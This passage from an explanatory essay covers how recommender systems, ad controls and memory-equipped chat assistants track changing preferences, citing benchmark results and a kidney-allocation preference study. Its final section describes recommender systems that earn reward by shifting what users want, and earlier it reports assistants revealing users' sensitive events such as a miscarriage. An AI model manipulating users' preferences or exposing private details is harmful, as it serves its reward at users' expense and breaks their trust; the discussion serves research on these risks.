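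Official audits provide limited evidence of whether user controls work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give users some control over recommendations, and *Beyond the Checkbox (2026)* reviews how auditors checked this. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. Meta's auditors reported that users could find and select the options, which doesn't show whether selecting them changed the recommendations.

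Castleman and Korolova's study comes closest to the women's situation because it tested advertisements, including ones about parenting. In early 2024 they recruited 110 Facebook users with young children and asked a random half to mark "See less" for parenting advertisements. Facebook tells people who do this that they "won't get as many ads about that topic". The table shows the average share of advertisements that were about parenting. Castleman and Korolova counted each partly related advertisement as half.

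| Group | Before | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Marked "See less": women aged 25 to 45 | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| Marked "See less": everyone else | 18.7% | 4.1% |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. However, it was in the intended direction, and each person supplied at most 22 advertisements, so the button may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. More worryingly, the button worked less well for women aged 25 to 45 than for everyone else. The evidence for this is weaker, since only 46 people in the parenting group used the button, but these women are the most likely to need it after a loss.

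Castleman and Korolova think the button has little effect because Meta built it for an older system, in which advertisers chose their audience by interest. Blocking an interest does little if the newer software finds the same people through their behaviour. This would also help explain why controls on video feeds have done better. In an earlier test with automated accounts, YouTube's "Not interested" button removed 88 percent of unwanted recommendations on average (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). However, 44 percent of people in an accompanying survey did not know the button existed.

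There seems to be no independent audit of feed resets, which clear a person's recommendations all at once. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) says that recommendations will gradually personalise again based on what users interact with. Fortune (2024) reported that the reset does not delete the user's data. A reset might therefore give someone a few weeks without pregnancy content, but that content could well return if she spends those weeks in pregnancy-loss groups.

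### Would better updating mean more surveillance?

The premise about harm was weak for film recommendations but is much stronger here. Whether companies can reasonably avoid the harm is a harder question, because the drawbacks of doing so include a loss of privacy.

Golpayegani argues that companies could detect losses themselves. Software that can detect a pregnancy from a few searches could also detect when a user searches about miscarriage or joins a support group. It could then stop the baby advertisements and perhaps recommend suitable care.

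This would mean watching women more closely at one of the worst times of their lives. Many would mind a company recording their miscarriage even more than they minded it recording their pregnancy, and some of the support groups Golpayegani mentions are anonymous. European law is also moving towards less tracking. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that Meta must restrict its use of personal data for targeted advertising even when users have consented, according to JURIST's *Meta sued over targeted advertising practices in Europe*.

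The software would also often be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 200 pregnancies end in a loss, that all 50 of those women search for information about miscarriage, and that half of the other 150 women do so because they are worried (both search rates are invented). Then 75 of the 125 women who searched are still pregnant, and an offer of bereavement support would be horrible for them to receive.

However, stopping the baby advertisements for all 125 would do very little harm, because those who are still pregnant would miss only some offers on prams. A company that already sees these searches could therefore stop the advertisements when there is doubt, without working out who has had a loss or keeping a record of it. It could also stop treating any woman as pregnant a few weeks after inferring that she is, unless she confirms it, which needs no new data. The cost would fall mainly on companies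 that sell baby products.

The other reply to the privacy objection is to let people correct the profile, reset it or switch it off. They then decide what to disclose, and the company doesn't need to detect the loss. But this leaves a grieving person to find the right setting in every app and shop that has a profile of her, and the audits suggest that some of those settings will not work. Also, if a woman turns off only pregnancy advertisements in her fifth month, the company can guess why, unless a rule prevents it from using her choice as data.

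Switching off all personalised advertising reveals much less about a person, since people do it for many reasons. Open Rights Group notes that Meta could still show advertisements that are untargeted or that match the content around them. Matching could put an advertisement for maternity wear beside a discussion in a pregnancy-loss forum, but the company could prevent that by excluding such advertisements from the forum, without knowing anything about its readers.

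## Chat assistants that remember their users

People can tell a chat assistant what they want in plain words, which they cannot do with most advertising systems. Someone who once tells ChatGPT that they are vegetarian can expect vegetarian suggestions from then on. But few people tell the assistant when a preference no longer holds. The assistant often has to infer the change from something else the user mentions, such as a new job or a broken leg, and tests show that assistants are bad at this.

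### How assistants carry preferences between conversations

Talking to a language model does not normally change the model, so an assistant's information about its user has to come from text supplied with each new question. The most complete option is to supply every past conversation. To reduce the amount of text, developers can use *retrieval*, in which software searches the past conversations and supplies only the parts that best match the question. They can also have a language model write notes about the user and supply those. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 processed about 417,000 tokens (word fragments) per question when given a simulated user's full history, and about 5,300 when given notes instead.

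ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of notes ChatGPT wrote during conversations, mostly when users asked it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to become outdated. Someone who had asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and revises what ChatGPT remembers. In 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around a newer version of this process. When a trip ends, the system can now change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

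Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for the change. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. These are large gains, but many errors remain. The Singapore trip is also an easy case because the note includes an end date, which a note about someone's taste in restaurants would not.

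Users can correct what ChatGPT remembers about them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory and the chat it came from, along with any files or connected apps that contain the same information.

Anthropic's assistant Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. It now adds to its memory during them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation should reflect it. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, so a preference for one project need not affect another. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*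 reports that Claude saves certain sensitive topics only if the user has turned this on, and shows a notice each time.

### How often life events change preferences

Before testing assistants, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how often events in people's lives change what they want. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, producing 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

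Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events, 17.5 percent met this definition, and the ratings that moved that much did so by 3.64 points on average. The share rises to 45.7 percent if the minimum move is two points and falls to 6.6 percent if it is four.

The events may not have caused all of these changes. People's ratings vary from one survey to the next for no lasting reason, and, as with Netflix's stars, a rating can change when the underlying taste has not. Comparing these events with planned events that fell through would show how much change would have happened anyway, but Li and colleagues left cancelled events out of their estimate. The participants were also unusual in that about 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training and almost all were under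 40. The estimate covers only planned events, so it leaves out bereavements, redundancies and accidents, which might change people more.

Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that an assistant should usually keep an old preference after hearing about an event. When an event did change someone's preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved. The chance that a given rating moved as part of such a change was therefore about $0.175 \times 2.6/6$, or 8 percent. An assistant that discarded a user's related old preferences whenever they mentioned a new experience would be wrong far more often than right.

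### A test with the old preference among the answers

HorizonBench tests whether a model can identify the preferences that do change. Its software first sets what each of 360 simulated users prefers and when that will change. A language model then writes six months of conversations to match. Researchers therefore know the right answer at every point, which they could not learn from real chat logs. A life event has a 15 percent chance of changing a simulated user's preferences, a figure based on the human study. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, though later conversations may reflect it.

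One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she enjoys the assistant's imagery and asks for more stories. Her restaurant then has a fire and she wins a heritage award, and by the end of November she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate in December, she asks for a confidence boost. The model being tested must choose among five replies: an inspiring story, a three-step plan, some questions for reflection, a list of quick tips and a few words of sympathy. The correct choice is the plan, because the story fits the preference she had in September.

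To check whether people could answer such questions, Li and colleagues took 60 of them and showed three people the old preference, what the user had said about the event, and five possible preferences. The majority chose the intended new preference 86.7 percent of the time, and all three did so 70 percent of the time. Their task was much easier than the models', which had to use the full history, about as long as a 400-page book. But unclear questions don't explain the models' low scores. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended answer, the models were right only 29.9 percent of the time.

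The full test has 4,245 questions, of which 59 percent are about preferences that have changed. Li and colleagues gave them to 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the full history each time. The models averaged 26.3 percent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. When one of a question's four wrong options was an outdated answer, models that got the question wrong chose that option 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly.

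### Why the scores are so low and the gap so small

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20 percent, which is worse than random guessing, because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. To exclude questions that could be answered from the wording alone, they kept only those that five models all answered wrongly without the full history. On the remaining questions, language models tend to pick a wrong answer when they go by plausibility. A model that makes little use of the history and picks the most plausible answer will therefore do worse than one that picks at random.

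This filter removed more than 90 percent of the candidate questions. If the five models had guessed at random, about a third would have remained ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the models could often find the right answer without the full history. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter so that only three of the five models had to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 percent. The 52.8 percent is therefore a score on unusually hard questions and is weak evidence of how often an assistant misjudges its user in ordinary use.

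The same selection helps explain the small gap between changed and unchanged preferences. Models averaged only 27.9 percent on unchanged preferences, so most could not reliably use even a preference that had stayed the same. If a model misses the relevant conversations, it makes no difference whether the preference later changed. Some of the stronger models had larger gaps, such as 6.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 points.

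Outdated preferences also account for only a small part of the errors. Suppose that a share $f$ of wrong answers comes from following the old preference, and that the rest are spread evenly over the four wrong options. Then

$$f + \frac{1-f}{4} = 0.292$$

which gives $f \approx 0.06$, or about one error in 18. Even this excess comes almost entirely from the questions that OpenAI's o3 model wrote, where models chose the old preference in 38.2 percent of their errors. On the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 25.7 and 24.6 percent, about what chance would produce.

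A further test with shorter histories gives more support to the idea that models have a specific problem with updating. When the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, accuracy on unchanged preferences was slightly higher, but the gap widened to 5.7 points and outdated answers made up 47.7 percent of errors. Models may be more likely to follow an old preference after it has changed when they can find it more easily. Still, the main results are better evidence that models often miss a user's current preferences than that they strongly favor old ones.

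### One sentence that helps

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. To find out whether the models failed because the evidence was buried in a long history, they cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that reflected the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says that their preference has changed and what it is now.

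| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant did not help either model, even though it cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. Stating the change improved GPT-6 Astra by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 11. The models had the evidence but did not draw the conclusion that most people drew from similar evidence.

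The result is clearer for GPT-6 Astra. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no real difference to its score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it added 16.9 points. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence added 4.6 points and the paraphrase 6.7, so some of its improvement may have had little to do with the content of the added sentence. Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong. The filter probably also accounts for some of these errors, because it selected questions where a wrong reply sounds more appealing.

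### Why searching the history fails

All five models in this test did worse with retrieval. When Claude Opus 4.5 received ten retrieved messages instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 percent to between 40 and 43 percent, depending on the search method. The five models chose the old preference in 37 to 47 percent of their errors.

Retrieval software looks for text that resembles the question. If Mei Ling asks for encouragement, it will find the conversation in which she asked for stories, because both are about emotional support. Her account of the restaurant fire doesn't mention how she likes to be encouraged, so the software has no basis for selecting it. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1 percent. A better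 search engine would not solve this, because nobody wrote down the connection between the fire and the new preference, so it has to be inferred.

Notes have a different weakness because the model must select what to record before it receives the question. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to record any preference that had changed and why. Both still did worse with their notes than with the conversations themselves, as the last row of the table shows. If the model doesn't identify the fire as relevant while writing, the notes will include the old preference but omit the evidence against it.

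### When a change in circumstances undoes a memory

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes, including those in people's health, homes and routines. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant obviously shouldn't plan a cycling commute after hearing it.

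STALE has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a long conversation history, and three questions about each. The first is a direct question about whether the old information still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as help with planning this week's commute, which the assistant can only answer well by taking the injury into account. The table shows the share of correct answers.

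| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model, scoring 55.2 percent overall. It usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked, but went along with the same fact when it was assumed in the question. This problem is realistic because people's requests are full of assumptions. But a user who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan may have a good reason, and an assistant should not refuse because of something they said months ago. It should mention the injury and help anyway.

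The last row shows CUPMem, a method that Chao and colleagues built to deal with outdated memories. Most memory systems store new information beside the old and leave the model to work out which is current when it answers a question. LightMem, one of these systems, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still got 99 percent of those cases wrong. CUPMem instead checks old memories whenever new information comes in, and marks each affected memory as still valid, out of date, replaced or uncertain. It also checks memories about related parts of the user's life. For example, if the user reports an injury, it checks what it has stored about their commute.

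CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent, the highest in the study. But on ordinary requests, which are what people mostly make, GPT-4o mini with CUPMem scored 37.5 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63 percent without it. Chao and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so CUPMem may do less well elsewhere.

A broken leg also doesn't end someone's love of cycling. The old memory is wrong about this week's commute but will probably be right again in the spring, so deleting it would be a mistake. CUPMem keeps outdated memories as history. *PACMI* (2026) has a similar design that tracks which memories depend on one another and keeps the outdated ones. In film recommendation, too, keeping old ratings with their dates worked better than discounting them.

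Some of STALE's scenarios call for more caution than the test rewards. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved away, but they might equally be on holiday. If so, an assistant that silently changed their home address would introduce an error.

### When interests fade

HorizonBench and STALE rely on changes that language models invented. *PersonaMem-v3* starts from more than a million real records of people liking, watching or skipping posts on social media over 30 days. To protect privacy, an earlier project at Meta had pooled the records of groups of about ten people with similar interests and drawn simulated users from each pool. Jiang and colleagues took 200 of these users and had GPT-5.5 write matching personalities, messages and chatbot conversations.

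The data contained 1,554 sustained patterns of interest. Of these, 77 percent kept recurring, 13 percent faded, 8 percent were new and growing, and about 1 percent were short bursts. Like the human study, this suggests that most preferences last at least a few weeks. But each simulated user combines several real people, so an interest may appear to fade only because the later records came from someone else in the pool. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how individuals change.

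The best system scored 53.7 percent across all the tasks in PersonaMem-v3, which range from ranking posts to drafting messages. One task tests whether an assistant stops using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it has expired. GPT-5.5 did well on this task with written notes, scoring about 80 percent and relying on the expired interest in 25.7 percent of cases. With the full history, it scored 73.1 percent. With Mem0, a memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves the closest matches, it scored 56.9 percent and relied on the expired interest in 51.4 percent of cases.

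Notes probably helped here, but not in HorizonBench, because the evidence was different. GPT-5.5 went through the user's activity in order, adding and removing notes as it went. When someone stops looking at cruises, their activity shows that the interest has ended, and a model that regularly revises its notes can drop it. But a model could not learn from revising its notes that a restaurant fire had changed how someone likes to receive advice.

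Assistants can also bring up accurate memories that users don't want mentioned. Jiang and colleagues added a sensitive recent event, such as a miscarriage or a divorce, to some users' histories and checked whether assistants mentioned it when answering unrelated questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6 percent of cases when it had the full history and in 6.5 percent when it worked from notes. For the women who wanted baby advertisements to stop after a loss, an assistant that kept mentioning the loss would be little better than the advertisements.

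### When old and new preferences are both in view

Models often follow a user's old preference even when the user has made a new one clear. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which a user's preference had been updated or reversed, and recorded which memories each system retrieved. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6 percent of cases, but Qwen3-8B, the small model using it, answered only 24.1 percent of those cases correctly. With another memory system, Mem0, the same model was right 53.1 percent of the time when it saw only the new preference and 26.4 percent when it saw both.

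A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much better when it could read the whole conversation, answering 77.7 percent of the questions correctly and using the outdated preference in 16.3 percent. With Mem0, its accuracy fell to 56.9 percent and its use of outdated preferences rose to 41.4 percent. A conversation usually shows which preference replaced which, but a memory system that breaks it into separate facts can lose that information.

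Simple prompts did not fix the problem. When Xiang and colleagues asked the model "Are you sure?" after it answered, average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points across four set-ups. Telling the model to use memories only when appropriate helped it set aside a preference that conflicted with the facts, but made it worse at using preferences that were still valid.

### Asking the user

The most promising remedy may be for the assistant to ask users whether their preferences have changed. Adding one sentence in which the user stated their new preference helped GPT-6 Astra more than removing over 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text. After hearing about Mei Ling's fire and award, for example, an assistant could ask whether she still wants stories when she needs encouragement. HorizonBench does not let models ask such questions, because they can only choose one of five replies.

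The human study suggests that if an assistant checked after every new experience its user mentioned, it would find little change more than four times out of five. People would soon tire of the questions. It would be better to ask when the answer affects something hard to undo, such as a booking, and otherwise to make a reasonable guess that the user can easily correct. If the assistant tells Mei Ling a story when she wanted a plan, she can say so, and the assistant then has the statement it needed.

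It is reasonable to expect companies that build assistants to remove a trip from the assistant's memory after its date has passed, and to make the assistant follow a new preference once the user has stated it. It would be much harder to require them to detect every change that a life event implies, because the best models still often fail at this and a wrong inference can replace a preference that the person still has.

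## Kidney allocation: telling a changed mind from an unsteady answer

Even when people say directly what they want, they may say something different a few days later. A system that updates on the new answer will be right if they have changed their minds and wrong if they were only wavering. *Moral Change or Noise?* studies this problem in decisions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, where mistakes matter far more than they do for films.

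Software already helps match donated kidneys with patients, and some researchers want it to reflect the public's moral views. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers usually survey people just once, which works only if people would give the same answers next week.

### The same choice ten times

Researchers at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University asked members of the public to choose between pairs of hypothetical patients. They described each patient by eight features:

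- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours of work per week after the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of these, 132 completed all five, over about eight days on average.

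Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one hard pair, patient A has waited nine years to B's seven, could work 40 hours a week to B's 30, has no violent crimes to B's two, and is a normal weight while B is underweight. But B has four children to A's two, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, does not drink, and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

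*Response stability* is the share of showings in which a person gave their more frequent answer:

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times they saw the pair}}$$

Someone who completes five sessions sees each repeated pair ten times. If they choose patient A seven times, their response stability is 0.7. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 0.62, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck.

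On average, people went against their usual choice in 6 to 20 percent of answers, depending on the pair, and did so more often for harder pairs. At 20 percent, they were roughly halfway between perfect consistency and choosing at random. The earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues ran for ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, with 52 people, participants went against their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time for easy pairs and 12 to 14 percent for hard ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

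Rushing does not seem to be the main cause, because people in the same experiment took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

*Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the instability is more than random noise, because it was greater when people found a pair difficult, used more features or thought for longer. But random noise would also produce more changed answers in difficult cases. Under the "noisily rational" formula, a person with fixed preferences goes against their usual answer 6 percent of the time when $\beta(U(A) - U(B))$ is 2.75, and 20 percent of the time when it is 1.39. Halving the gap in value between the two patients is enough to explain the whole range without anyone changing their mind.

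### Comparing one session with the next

The researchers also used the pairs that did not repeat. For each person, they fitted a separate model to the 60 answers from each session, which estimated how the person weighed the eight features. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs, and measured how often the predictions matched. Two models will sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers corrected for this:

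$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs when chance would give 50 percent, the score is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. This is some evidence of lasting change, because if people only wavered from day to day, sessions a week apart would be as similar as sessions two days apart. But the tendency was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

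Two session models can also disagree when the person has not changed, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88 to 89 percent of pairs, before any correction for chance. Models of the same real person agreed on 80 to 81 percent, and models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's session models would therefore have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

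Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the invented participants never wavered, so the rest could also come from people who kept the same rule and wavered over close calls. *Moral Change or Noise?* does not report this kind of comparison, so its figures don't show how much of the disagreement came from the people.

### Simpler rules and shifting ones

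The researchers divided participants into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Simple rules became simpler |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | More complex rules became simpler |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Many features in use, with little change |
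| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Many features in use, with shifting weights |

People in the first two groups relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. A preference model should ignore the change in the first case and update on it in the second.

The last group is just as hard to interpret. They answered faster than the third group, which suggests less careful thought, but they may also have preferred to judge each case separately. The measure of how far their weights shifted adds up the size of the changes between sessions, including errors in fitting the models. It can only rise, so it can't distinguish someone who moved steadily towards a new view from someone who went back and forth.

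AI models predicted the last group's choices worst. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though GPT-2 made more errors than the first network in every group.

These errors do not show that the models were out of date. If someone goes against their usual answer 20 percent of the time, a model that predicts their usual answer perfectly will still be wrong 20 percent of the time. A better test is to train a model on one session and see whether it gets worse at predicting later ones. For the least steady group, this decline was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. The error rate of models trained on the first session rose by about four percentage points by the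 end of the study. More frequent updating might prevent that rise, but it would not remove the errors caused by wavering. The argument for a duty to update assumes that builders can avoid a static model's errors by updating it, but here that seems true of only a small share of the errors.

### Why following every new answer fails

Suppose Ruth and Sam each see the same pair ten times, and their choices in order are:

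| | Choices |
|---|---|
| Ruth | A A A A A A A B B B |
| Sam | A B A A B A A A B A |

Ruth and Sam both have a response stability of 0.7, but Ruth seems to have changed her mind and Sam seems to be wavering. A system that always adopts the latest answer would handle Ruth well, but would reverse its view of Sam six times. If Sam's answers vary at random around a fixed 70–30 preference, guessing that he will repeat his last answer is wrong 42 percent of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$), while guessing his usual answer is wrong 30 percent of the time. The system would often mistake a temporary state, such as tiredness, for a change in his preference.

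A system that averages all the answers would be right about Sam, but it would keep favouring patient A on Ruth's behalf until she had chosen B five more times. The blending rule of Tomašev and colleagues, with a moderate $\lambda$, would be a little wrong about both Sam and Ruth.

Even Ruth's pattern could be chance. There are 120 ways to order seven As and three Bs, and one of them has all the Bs at the end. Among hundreds of people answering six repeated pairs each, a few would probably produce such a sequence without changing their minds.

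Developers could leave out people who answer inconsistently, but this can change the overall verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Nobody has shown that models trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

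Another option is to drop weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. Slight preferences were much less consistent than strong ones, so the paper tests models only on the strong ones. This is sensible for a test, but kidney software needs guidance most when the choice between two patients is close. Boerstler and colleagues note that the hard pairs also reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

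### How to tell a change of mind from wavering

One way to tell a changed mind from an unsteady answer is to repeat a question within a session. If Sam contradicts himself as often within 20 minutes as he does across days, we have little reason to think his views change from day to day. If he is consistent within each session but not between them, something changed in between, though it may only have been his mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* collected repeats within sessions, but its stability score combines them with repeats across sessions.

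People can also give inconsistent answers within a session without being careless. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose between gambles several times in a row and were told that the question was the same. Even so, 71 percent gave different answers, almost always when neither option was clearly better. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims might likewise choose each of them some of the time. Their view would be stable, so a model would be wrong to record a change of mind after each answer.

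Sometimes a person has no view to record. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Asking which score was the person's current preference would make little sense.

Persistence is better evidence of a real change, and it takes at least three rounds of questions to detect. If people only waver, an answer that differs from the other two is equally likely to come in any round. If changes last, it will seldom come in the second, because people who switch don't switch back. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied this reasoning to 183 questions from a large American survey that asked the same people three times, about two years apart. They analysed three groups of respondents separately. In 71 percent of the resulting data sets,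 the answers fitted temporary deviations from a settled view better than lasting change, and in 16 percent lasting change fitted better. The method detected lasting change in gun ownership, as one would expect, since people who buy a gun usually keep it. It cannot show how many people changed, but the results suggest that a new answer to a survey question is usually temporary.

People's reasons can reveal changes that their choices don't show. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar kidney decisions, and four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One had called working hours irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". A model based only on this person's choices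 would detect a new weight on working hours, but not the underlying concern for quality of life. Stated reasons are not fully reliable, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the steadiest participants based their choices on few features but reported that more features mattered.

The most direct method is to show people the conflict between their answers and ask which one they stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people say which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices between lotteries broke those principles. Many revised their choices. Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, found that asking people about conflicts between their choices and their stated reasons improved estimates of their values. However, people may pick an answer just to look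 consistent, or the question itself may change their view. Kidney allocation policy does not need to be revised after every survey, so policymakers have time to ask these follow-up questions.

Choices alone cannot show why a change lasted. Ruth might have thought harder about what patients deserve, or she might have found a quick rule and kept using it. Both would produce the same record of choices, however long the researchers followed her.

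### Two weeks of hypothetical patients

The study lasted at most two weeks, so it could hardly detect the slower changes that come with age, illness or public debate. Participants learned nothing new about the patients between sessions and never saw what happened to them, so their later answers could benefit only from practice and further thought. This makes those answers a weaker reason to update a model than the later judgements described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, which people make after seeing the consequences.

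Participants also knew that their answers would not affect who received a kidney. If a patient's life had depended on the choice, they might have wavered less, or they might have wavered more because the decision would have been more painful. Doctors who make such decisions regularly may answer more consistently than members of the public, and patients choosing their own treatment are in a different situation from both groups.

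## Systems that change the preferences they track

In the cases so far, people mostly changed for reasons that had little to do with the systems tracking them. They tired of romantic films, lost a pregnancy, or reconsidered which patient should get a kidney. But systems can also change what people want. If developers reward a system for satisfying its users' current preferences, it can earn that reward by learning what users want and supplying it, or by getting them to want something easier to supply.

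Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why a service might benefit from changing its users' preferences. The service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and users with a strong taste for one kind of content may click more than users with mild tastes.

A system's influence on the preferences it tracks is a more serious objection to simple updating than delay or noise. One premise of the argument for a duty to update is that static models do harm by making errors. But a system that changes its users' preferences and records each change can keep its model accurate throughout while the users end up worse off.

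### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually model a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function. Developers train the system to find a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

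In 2024, Carroll and colleagues dropped the fixed reward function. In their version, the dynamic reward MDP, $\theta$ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. It changes along with the situation $s$:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A transition function gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current ones and the system's action $a_t$. Because the action can affect $\theta_{t+1}$, the system can change the person as well as the world. Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any action, including actions the system takes when the person is in a different state of mind. People can therefore have preferences about how a system should treat them after they have changed.

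Perfect updating corresponds to the *real-time reward*, which adds up the person's evaluation of each step as they are at that step:

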